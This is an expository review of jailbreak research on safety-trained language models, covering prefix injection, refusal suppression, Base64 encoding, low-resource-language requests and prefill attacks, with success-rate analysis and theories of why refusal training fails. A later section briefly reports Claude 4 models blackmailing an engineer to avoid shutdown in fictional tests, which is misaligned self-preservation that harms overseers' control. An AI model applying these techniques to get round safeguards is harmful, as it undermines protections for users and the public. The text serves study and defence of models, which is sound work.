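# Affirmative-opening and low-resource-language jailbreaks of safety-trained language models

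## How models are trained to refuse and how a failure is counted

A jailbreak of a language model is a change to a request, or to the way someone runs the model, that draws out an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on elaborate role play or on long computer searches for text that disrupts the model's refusals. Two much simpler methods have worked repeatedly since 2023. One makes the model's reply begin with words of agreement (an affirmative opening), which makes a refusal unlikely. The other puts the request in a low-resource language, one with little available training text, such as Zulu or Yoruba. Neither method takes much technical skill, so both are good tests of what a model learns from refusal training.

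### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens: short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token by those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the model supplies

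P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of the t-th token given the request and everything already in the reply. Multiplying these probabilities along the reply gives the probability of the whole. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The software can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or it can always take the likeliest one ("temperature 0"), as the main experiments of 2023 did to keep chance out of their results.

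A model computes the next token of a reply the same way whether it generated the earlier tokens or a person typed them in, for example by starting the reply with "Sure, here is".

### From prediction to refusal

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

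Base models also rarely refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the base model Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions and counted harmful output in 68.6% of cases. The chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned for safety, produced harmful output in none.

The standard recipe for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example replies to prompts, and the base model trained on about 13,000 prompts with such replies, still by predicting the next token. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a second network,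 the reward model, learned to score the preferred replies higher. The language model then wrote its own replies, and training pushed it towards those that scored well.

Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the fine-tuned model it started from, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score of reply y to request x. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward: the average score over requests from the training set and replies that π itself writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is

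KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

again averaged over replies that π writes. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π comes to favour replies that were improbable under π₀. Suppose that, for some request, the starting model refuses 10% of the time and the trained model 90%. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. The number β sets the price of such a change. With a small β the model can chase reward freely, and with a large one it stays close to where it began.

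The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model optimized heavily against it can learn to produce replies that score well without being good. After RLHF alone lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

Lambert explains that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given text, whereas RLHF compares whole replies and so also teaches the model what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, fits the model to the ranked replies without a separate reward model. Developers now usually add a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

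Safety fine-tuning is the use of SFT, RLHF or DPO to teach refusal. InstructGPT is a weak example, because during training the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation. Developers trained later models on safety data with the same methods, so that refusing a harmful request earned more reward than complying. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

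Both terms of the objective are averages over requests from the training set and replies from the model itself. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, replies that begin badly rarely appear in training, so training has little chance to penalize how they continue. They call training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply "shallow safety alignment".

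A model can still generalize beyond its training data. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though very few of its fine-tuning examples were in those languages. But refusal may not generalize as far as helpfulness. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this failure mismatched generalization. They also describe a second failure, competing objectives, in which training for helpfulness or fluency outweighs safety training on a given prompt.

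### Refusals and levels of access

Refusals tend to be formulaic. On the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues used, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Wei and colleagues give a mild example of a prompt that draws a refusal, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" They define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to such a prompt by submitting a modified version of it.

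An attacker's access determines what they can modify. Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only type into a chat window and cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or earlier messages. This attacker can ask the model to begin with an affirmative opening (prefix injection) or translate the request, but the model still writes every word of the reply.

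A developer who uses a hosted model through its programming interface can write the system prompt and, on some services, the first tokens of the reply, which the model then continues. This is called a prefill, and it has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of developer documentation, recommended it for skipping preambles and forcing output into a fixed data format. The provider can also withdraw the feature. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for developer software, lists Claude 4.6 and later models as no longer supporting prefill.

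Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can then stop them from prefilling its responses. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes prefilling formally. The attacker fixes the first k tokens of the response, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model draws the next token from P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ) instead of starting from P(· | x), where x is the prompt. Whoever runs the model can also change the sampling settings, fine-tune the refusals away or switch off any filter that came with it. Hosted models often have separate input and output filters, so a success rate measured on a hosted service may reflect those filters as well as the model's training, while one measured on the weights alone reflects only the training.

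### Scoring a reply

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack. The rate depends on what counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves and sorted them into three groups: refused, answered (harmful and on topic) and unclear. When they encoded requests in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of them and refused only 6%. The other 91% of replies were unclear, mostly because the model could not interpret the request, so the low success rate is weak evidence about its safety training.

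The two main studies of translated requests adapted this scheme differently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) counts a reply as a success if it encourages the harm or offers at least one applicable step towards it. A reply that claims not to understand the language counts as a refusal. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) labels replies safe, unsafe or invalid, and "safe" covers any harmless reply as well as a refusal.

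None of these labels measures the quality of the answer. Wei and colleagues did not score quality or accuracy, although the answers often looked informative to them. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines this gap. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' 43% success rate against GPT-4 with requests in Scots Gaelic, and found the full replies generally vacuous or incoherent. They read the outputs but did not repeat the measurement, and Yong and colleagues' rule requires only one applicable step. Still, it is safer to read the 43% as how often GPT-4 engaged with the request than as how often it gave real help.

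To score usefulness, Souly and colleagues built an automated judge, a language model that reads the request and the reply and applies the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a willing but empty reply. The researchers compared this judge and several older ones with the median rating of five paid labelers on 1,361 replies. The crudest method, which searches for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success, overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers' own judge was off by 0.01, as was HarmBench, a classifier trained for this task.

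The overstatement arises partly because jailbreaks can make models worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best bypassed refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

Automated judges have improved since, but they still disagree. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same human-labeled replies. In one set of 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published accuracy and precision of one widely used judge, JailbreakBench, imply that it marked about 85 as successful, some 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. Its total is only modestly too high because the errors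 partly cancel, which they might not do for another attack. The best of the six, JADES, wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attempts as successful.

Mu's data are all in English. Deng and colleagues machine-translated replies in other languages into English and had GPT-4 judge them. In a trial with 15 prompts in 30 languages, GPT-4's judgments closely matched human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Struppek and colleagues are more cautious. They use two judges, hide the prefill from both, and count an attack as successful only when both find the reply seriously harmful.

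### One attempt or several

Some of the highest numbers in this literature are any-of-several rates, which count a request as answered if at least one of several attacks, languages or attempts works. These rates are higher when the successes overlap less. For example, a tester might put ten requests to a model in three languages. The model answers requests 1, 2 and 3 in the first language; 3, 4 and 5 in the second; and 6 and 7 in the third. The rates for the individual languages are 30%, 30% and 20%, but the any-of-several rate is 70% because the model answered seven of the ten requests in at least one language.

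The same pattern appears in real data. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of Deng and colleagues' prompts in Bengali, the language with the highest rate, but 44.76% of the prompts drew an unsafe reply in at least one language. The larger figure fairly describes the success rate of an attacker who can keep trying, as most can, but it overstates how often someone who asks once will get an unsafe reply.

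An any-of-several success rate also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts, since repeated attempts raise the rate even without an attack. Struppek and colleagues test 23 kinds of prefill in five wordings each, so they also put every request to the model 115 times with no prefill. They report the any-of-several rate alongside the rate for the single best kind of prefill, which still allows five tries.

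### What counts as a low-resource language

Many studies start from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes by the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 0 holds the 2,191 languages with almost none of either, 88% of those classified. Class 5, with the most, holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Yong and colleagues merge the six classes into three tiers. Deng and colleagues instead use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text.

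| Tier | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Classes 0–2: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | Under 0.1% of Common Crawl: Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| Middle | Class 3: Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 0.1% to 1%: Arabic, Korean, Thai |
| High | Classes 4–5: Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi, English | Over 1%: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese |

Bengali and Arabic each fall into different tiers under the two measures. The web-based measure may be better because models learn from far more than Wikipedia, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising Joshi and colleagues' classes along those lines. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that use the term, found limited consensus on what it means.

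How a study assigns languages to resource tiers can change its result. In Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, the average unsafe rate was 14.92% for low-resource languages and 11.32% for the middle tier. Without Bengali, which Yong and colleagues would have placed in the middle tier, the low-resource average drops to about 8.3%, below the middle tier. For GPT-4, the low-resource average remains higher after the same change, at roughly 8.9% against 4.1%. Figures for single languages are therefore safer to compare across studies than figures for tiers.

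## Asking the model to begin by agreeing, the 2023 experiments on GPT-4 and Claude

A user of an ordinary chatbot cannot write the first words of its reply but can ask the model to begin with particular words. In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues tested such requests and many other jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two of the most capable safety-trained models of the time, and on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They based many of the attacks on the two failure modes they had proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

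### The requests and the methods

The main dataset has 32 harmful requests. Half are all the harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues adapted the other half from an Anthropic dataset of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the models should be hard to jailbreak on these requests.

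A second dataset has 317 requests that GPT-4 generated. Wei and colleagues kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude declined when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not tune their attacks to it.

The researchers ran 30 methods on the 32 requests. One was a control that submitted each request unchanged, and a few others were altered versions of an attack. Four were popular role-play prompts from a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers also used each method to ask a harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn", to check that the model could still answer questions. They then ran the three strongest methods on the 317 requests. They labeled all of the about 5,500 replies by hand because software could not reliably read encoded or garbled ones. Before publishing, they shared their findings with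 OpenAI and Anthropic, and they left the exact prompts for the strongest attacks out of the paper.

### Why a requested opening can work

In prefix injection, the prompt contains a harmful request and an instruction to begin the reply with a particular text. Wei and colleagues choose text that looks innocuous but that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. They explain that the model follows the instruction because the opening is harmless in itself and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun with agreement, the model is more likely to answer than refuse, because refusals rarely follow such openings in its pretraining text.

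The two steps correspond to two probabilities. If x′ is the modified prompt and a is the opening it asks for, then

P(answer | x′) = P(a | x′) · P(answer | x′, a) + P(not a | x′) · P(answer | x′, not a).

The attack works through the first product, which is the chance that the model writes the opening multiplied by the chance that it then answers. A model that writes the opening 60% of the time, and then answers half the time, produces a harmful answer in 30% of cases by this route. Safety training can lower either factor, by making the model decline to write the opening or by making it refuse afterward. Wei and colleagues labeled only the outcome of each reply, so their labels don't show which factor was low when an attack failed. A prefill removes the first step by supplying the opening for the model.

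Refusal suppression tells the model to leave out the usual ingredients of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers, rather than dictating how the reply opens. Wei and colleagues argue that because the model is trained to follow instructions, it becomes less likely to write the tokens that normally start a refusal, which makes the first tokens of an answer relatively more likely. Once the answer is under way, pretraining strongly favors continuing it over abruptly reversing.

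Each attack has a control that keeps its form but removes the part that is supposed to make it work. The control for prefix injection asks the model to begin with "Hello!", which a refusal can naturally follow. The control for refusal suppression reverses the rules so that they encourage apologies and disclaimers. If extra instructions were enough to distract a model from its safety training, the controls should work about as well as the attacks.

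### The results, and how much 32 requests can show

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered, with the number answered in brackets. These numbers were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Prefix injection | 22% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Control: begin with "Hello!" | 6% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Refusal suppression | 25% (8) | 16% (5) |
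| Control: inverted rules | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Base64, for both request and reply | 34% (11) | 38% (12) |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% (18) | 66% (21) |
| The same three with two further techniques | 94% (30) | 81% (26) |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% (32) | 100% (32) |

Each of the 32 requests changes the success rate by about three percentage points, so the rates for single attacks are rough. Seven successes in 32 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 39% (a 95% Wilson interval). Claude's rate of zero is also uncertain, because a model that answered 9% of such requests would still refuse 32 in a row about one time in 20. Both calculations treat the requests as a random sample, but they were hand-picked.

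The evidence that the wording of the opening matters is fairly weak. GPT-4 answered seven requests with the eager opening and two with "Hello!". In the case most favorable to the hypothesis, those two were also among the seven, leaving five requests that GPT-4 answered only with the eager opening. If the wording made no difference, each of the five would have been equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in 16. The evidence for refusal suppression is stronger. GPT-4 answered eight requests under the rules and none under the inverted rules, a split that by the same reasoning would arise by chance one time in 128. For Claude the split was five to none.

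The combined attacks succeeded far more often than any of their parts. On Claude, prefix injection alone succeeded on no requests, and the other two methods in the smallest combination succeeded on 12 and 5, so separately the three methods succeeded on at most 17 different requests. Together they succeeded on 21, so at least four requests drew an answer only when the methods were combined. Wei and colleagues did not test this combination without prefix injection, so the contribution of the affirmative opening is unknown. The largest combination was not the strongest on Claude, which answered 27 requests under a version with one technique fewer.

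Success rates were also high on the larger dataset of 317 requests, where the largest combination of attacks succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude, with margins of error of three to four points. At least one of the three methods worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These rates are more informative than the 100% for any of 28 attacks, since an attacker needs only three tries. Prefix injection was not among the three, so its success rate as a single attack was measured only on the smaller set of 32 requests.

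The role-play results suggest caution in reading Claude's resistance to prefix injection as a sign that training had solved part of the problem. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and three of the four popular role-play prompts never succeeded against it. (Their text gives 0% for all such attacks, but their table records three successes in 32 for the fourth.) The same four prompts had success rates between 0% and 75% against GPT-4. Yet under two of them Claude also failed the harmless question about the unicorn. Training seems to have taught Claude to react to the form of those prompts as well as to the harm in a request, and the combined attacks showed that this did not protect it from prompts of another form.

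### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the failure that occurs when a prompt puts a model's pretraining and instruction-following objectives in conflict with its safety objective. The model must then either give the harmful answer or refuse in a way that its other training heavily penalizes. Prefix injection and refusal suppression are the standard examples.

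Mismatched generalization occurs when an input is outside the distribution of the safety training data but within the scope of the much broader pretraining data. The model can then understand and carry out the request, but its training to refuse does not take effect. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, which large models learn from web text, while safety data probably contain few harmful requests written in it. They also list translation into another language as an example.

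The Base64 experiments also show that the two failures can overlap. GPT-4 answered three of 32 requests when only the request was encoded, two when only the reply was to be encoded, and 11 when both were. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written influences whether the model goes on to refuse, which is also how they explain prefix injection. Beginning a reply in Base64 may make a refusal less likely, just as beginning with agreement does.

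Their sorting of attacks is not always clear-cut. They discuss limits on writing style under competing objectives and unusual output formats under mismatched generalization, although both dictate the form of the reply. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still divides jailbreaks into the same two groups and places prefix injection and refusal suppression under competing objectives.

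Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) restate the scheme in terms of regions of text in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. Competing objectives arise where replies that the preference data mark as helpful overlap with replies they mark as harmful. Mismatched generalization arises in the part of the pretraining text that the preference data don't cover. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions where the safety data include some examples, but too few for the model to withstand small changes to a prompt. This third category is useful because safety training usually covers a kind of input only partly.

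Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a different explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that whether a jailbreak for one model also works on another depends on how strong it is on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Training the first model to imitate the second, using only harmless prompts, made jailbreaks transfer better. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in these representations, and not merely safety training that fails to generalize. But the result does not rule out Wei and colleagues' account, because models that represent text similarly could also have similar gaps in what their safety training covers, and a jailbreak that exploits such a gap would transfer between them.

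Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. The attacks they designed from their hypotheses worked, which supports the hypotheses. But OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' parameters or training data, so the researchers could not check whether the safety data lacked Base64, or measure how improbable a refusal became after an affirmative opening. They called for open replications of safety-trained models so that others could test such claims.

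### Whether larger models would fix the problem

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will fix neither failure. For competing objectives, they start from the premise that the cause is what training optimizes rather than dataset or model size. They cite the RLHF objective of InstructGPT, which they write GPT-4 builds on. That objective includes a drift penalty and a pretraining term, so safety has to trade off against other goals even during safety training, and a larger model trained on the same objective has the same trade-off.

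The mathematics partly supports them. Leave out the pretraining term and take just the expected reward and the penalty with weight β. The model π that maximizes this objective satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Now compare two replies that both open with agreement, one of which goes on to answer and the other to refuse. If the refusal earns m more reward than the answer, training multiplies the odds of answering by exp(−m/β). Suppose that the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse after such an opening. Bringing the odds down to even takes a reward gap of β · ln 1000, or about 6.9β. Bringing them to 1,000 to 1 in favor of refusing takes twice that gap. The odds of a harmful answer never reach zero, and making the model larger does not change the form of the trade-off.

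Under the formula, the failure is also avoidable, because a developer can increase the reward gap or lower β until a harmful answer is very unlikely. But the formula describes ideal training, and Qi and colleagues point out that in actual training such replies may be too rare for the reward to act on them. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty term as measuring distance from the base model, but in InstructGPT it measures distance from the model after supervised fine-tuning. If that model already refuses harmful requests, the penalty helps to preserve the refusals. The pretraining term fits Wei and colleagues' argument better, because it directly rewards the model for continuing text as it would continue on the web.

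Their other evidence is that the same principles of attack worked on successive generations of OpenAI's models, even where the specific prompts had to change. Prefix injection succeeded on 28% of the 32 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% with GPT-4, a difference of two requests. Role play, which also relies on competing objectives, became less effective, with one prompt's success rate falling from 97% to 75% and another's from 66% to zero. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its safety training as well as its abilities, so neither pattern isolates the effect of scale. Later in 2023, Yong and colleagues found that prefix injection had become much less effective on GPT-4, so developers can weaken an attack without abandoning the usual sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining to remove the conflict between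 objectives altogether.

Wei and colleagues argue that mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. More data and larger models add abilities, but nothing guarantees that refusals will extend to each new one. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64-encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and it answered about a third of them. Wei and colleagues expected the same pattern with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. GPT-4 handled ROT13 unreliably, and 62% of its replies were unclear, but they thought GPT-5 might manage it.

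It is hard to dispute that safety training can fail to keep up with a model's capabilities, but even on Wei and colleagues' own figures it is less certain that it does. When they sent GPT-4 requests encoded in Base64 with no further instructions, it refused 81% of the time and answered 16%. Refusal training had evidently carried over to most Base64 requests, whether or not OpenAI had trained on any. There was still a partial gap, since GPT-4 answered only 3% of the same requests in plain English.

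Wei and colleagues also warn that the number of possible attacks may grow combinatorially as models gain abilities. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. No developer could train against every combination from a long list, but one fix could stop many of them if they exploit the same weakness.

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often made models' answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss shrinks substantially as the target model becomes more capable. The finding concerns answer quality, not how often attacks succeed. A newer model that is no easier to jailbreak than the last could therefore still pose a greater risk, because each successful attack yields more useful help.

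### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues conclude from the same results that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. They reason that a safeguard must detect a threat to stop it, and a filter built on a weaker model may miss threats that the stronger model can interpret. For instance, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request or reply encoded in it. Human reviewers can have the same difficulty.

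Wei and colleagues add that new abilities are hard to predict, so a developer cannot list in advance everything a filter will need to detect. Models can also help build attacks against themselves. In one experiment, the researchers asked each model to disguise a request in a way that it could later interpret. Claude used Base64, and GPT-4 used Spanish with look-alike symbols in place of letters. They conclude that a safeguard probably needs to be about as capable as the model to provide complete coverage.

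A filter could still block any message it cannot read, but this would turn away harmless users who write in code or in an uncommon language. It could also check only the reply, which is often in plain text even when the request is not. Wei and colleagues' figures suggest that this would have limited the damage from Base64, since GPT-4 answered only three of 32 encoded requests when the reply did not also have to be encoded. The case for parity is strongest when the filter cannot read either the request or the reply and the operator wants to support the form they are written in. Low-resource languages meet both conditions more naturally than Base64 does.

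A safeguard as capable as the model it protects can still fail. GPT-4 could use all its abilities when deciding whether to refuse, yet it still answered encoded requests that it understood. A safeguard must be able to understand an attack and must also be trained to apply that ability to unfamiliar inputs.

### How far later safety training has generalized

Safety training has changed a great deal since 2023. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, looked for the same weakness in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose training includes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. They report that combining three known techniques raised the attack success rate to 71.4%, from 14.3% for one technique alone. They take this as support for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had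 learned to handle the techniques separately but not together.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The test had 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, and 14.3% and 71.4% correspond to one and five of the seven categories. The paper defines the success rate as the share of replies judged harmful, but its table counts successful categories, and the paper does not explain what makes a category a success. It reports a separate rate for only one of the three techniques, so it does not show that the model resisted the other two. One pair of techniques reached 71.4% without the third. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that combining techniques works better than using them individually, but it adds only modest evidence from a single model. Because gpt-oss-20b went through several kinds of safety training, the test cannot single out RLHF as the cause.

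Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers could inspect and change the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents, using software tools to pursue a goal, but nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the bad behavior and concluded that a gap in the safety data was largely responsible. They suggest that where safety training gave too little coverage, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. This closely resembles mismatched generalization, although the model took a harmful action in a fictional scenario rather than answering a harmful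 request.

To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios built like the test, but the average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Even then, the benefit was mostly limited to similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

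Data less similar to the test worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these conversations produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate of misbehavior went back up to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training also improved behavior in the agentic tests, although the model never needed the tools.

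Wei and colleagues were right that safety training can leave gaps where a model has abilities, but those gaps can change, because how far refusal or good conduct spreads depends on the content of the training data as well as the range of inputs it covers. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, since that is a narrow problem, but they regard direct training as risky when failing a test is a symptom of a broader problem. Direct training is therefore a reasonable fix for prefix injection if the attack is a self-contained trick, but it may only remove the example that testers know about if the attack exposes a general conflict between following instructions and refusing.

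Some recent work intervenes earlier in training, in the direction Wei and colleagues proposed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then generalize to different values, depending on which documents they had seen. Kutasov and colleagues likewise reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with such documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Both results show that what a model learns before fine-tuning affects how the fine-tuning generalizes, though neither study tested prefix injection.

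Training directly against jailbreaks can also generalize beyond the training cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Another benchmark is still an easier test than an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

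In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, which now wants to use its methods to predict how a given round of training will affect a model's alignment.

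## Writing the first words of the reply, and how deep refusal training goes

Unlike prefix injection, a prefill gives the model no chance to decline the opening. The continuation shows how much of the model's refusal training still works after first words it did not generate.

The standard explanation of why prefills succeed comes from Qi and colleagues, who in June 2024 studied two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each family includes a base model and an "aligned" model that the developer had fine-tuned for safety, so the researchers could compare the two token by token. Wei and colleagues could not do this with GPT-4 or Claude.

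### A base model that starts with a refusal

Like Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned Gemma model nearly always refuses with a stock phrase. It began 96.7% of its replies to the 330 harmful instructions with "I am unable". To test how much of the models' safety depended on such phrases, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' replies with a refusal opening. GPT-4 rated each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

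Prefilling the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the base Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same words lowered the base Gemma model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%, below the aligned Gemma model's 2.1% without a prefill. Vaguer openings lowered the rates less, and "I apologize" alone left both base models at about 14%.

Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model can continue a refusal once it has begun, even without safety training. Safety fine-tuning could therefore teach a model only to begin a refusal after a harmful request, and the model would look almost perfectly safe in an ordinary test.

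### Where the two models differ

That a shortcut exists does not prove that developers' training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues measured where in a reply the aligned model's predictions differ from the base model's. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then fed both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

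KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)).

In both model families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. If safety training had worked at every depth, the divergence would have stayed high, because the aligned model would still have favored a refusal after 20 or 30 tokens of harmful text, while the base model would have favored continuing it.

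This pattern is the evidence for shallow safety alignment, but it may not be specific to safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the difference between base and fine-tuned models also fades over the course of a reply in ordinary conversation. Fine-tuning in general may mostly determine how a reply starts, and the start may just matter more than usual when the model should refuse.

### Prefilling the start of a harmful answer

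The direct test is to prefill the aligned model with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without a prefill. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 adds only about a point. The rate stays well below 100%, but even the base model, which had no safety training, reached only 68.6% on the same instructions under the same strict scoring. The comparison is loose because the base model had no prefill, but it suggests that 40 tokens remove most of the protection from refusal training. These prefills contained the beginning of an answer, so they are a stronger attack than a few words of agreement.

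A small calculation shows how a model can be so safe in one test and so unsafe in the other. Let h₁ be the first token of a harmful answer and h₂, h₃, … the rest. Then

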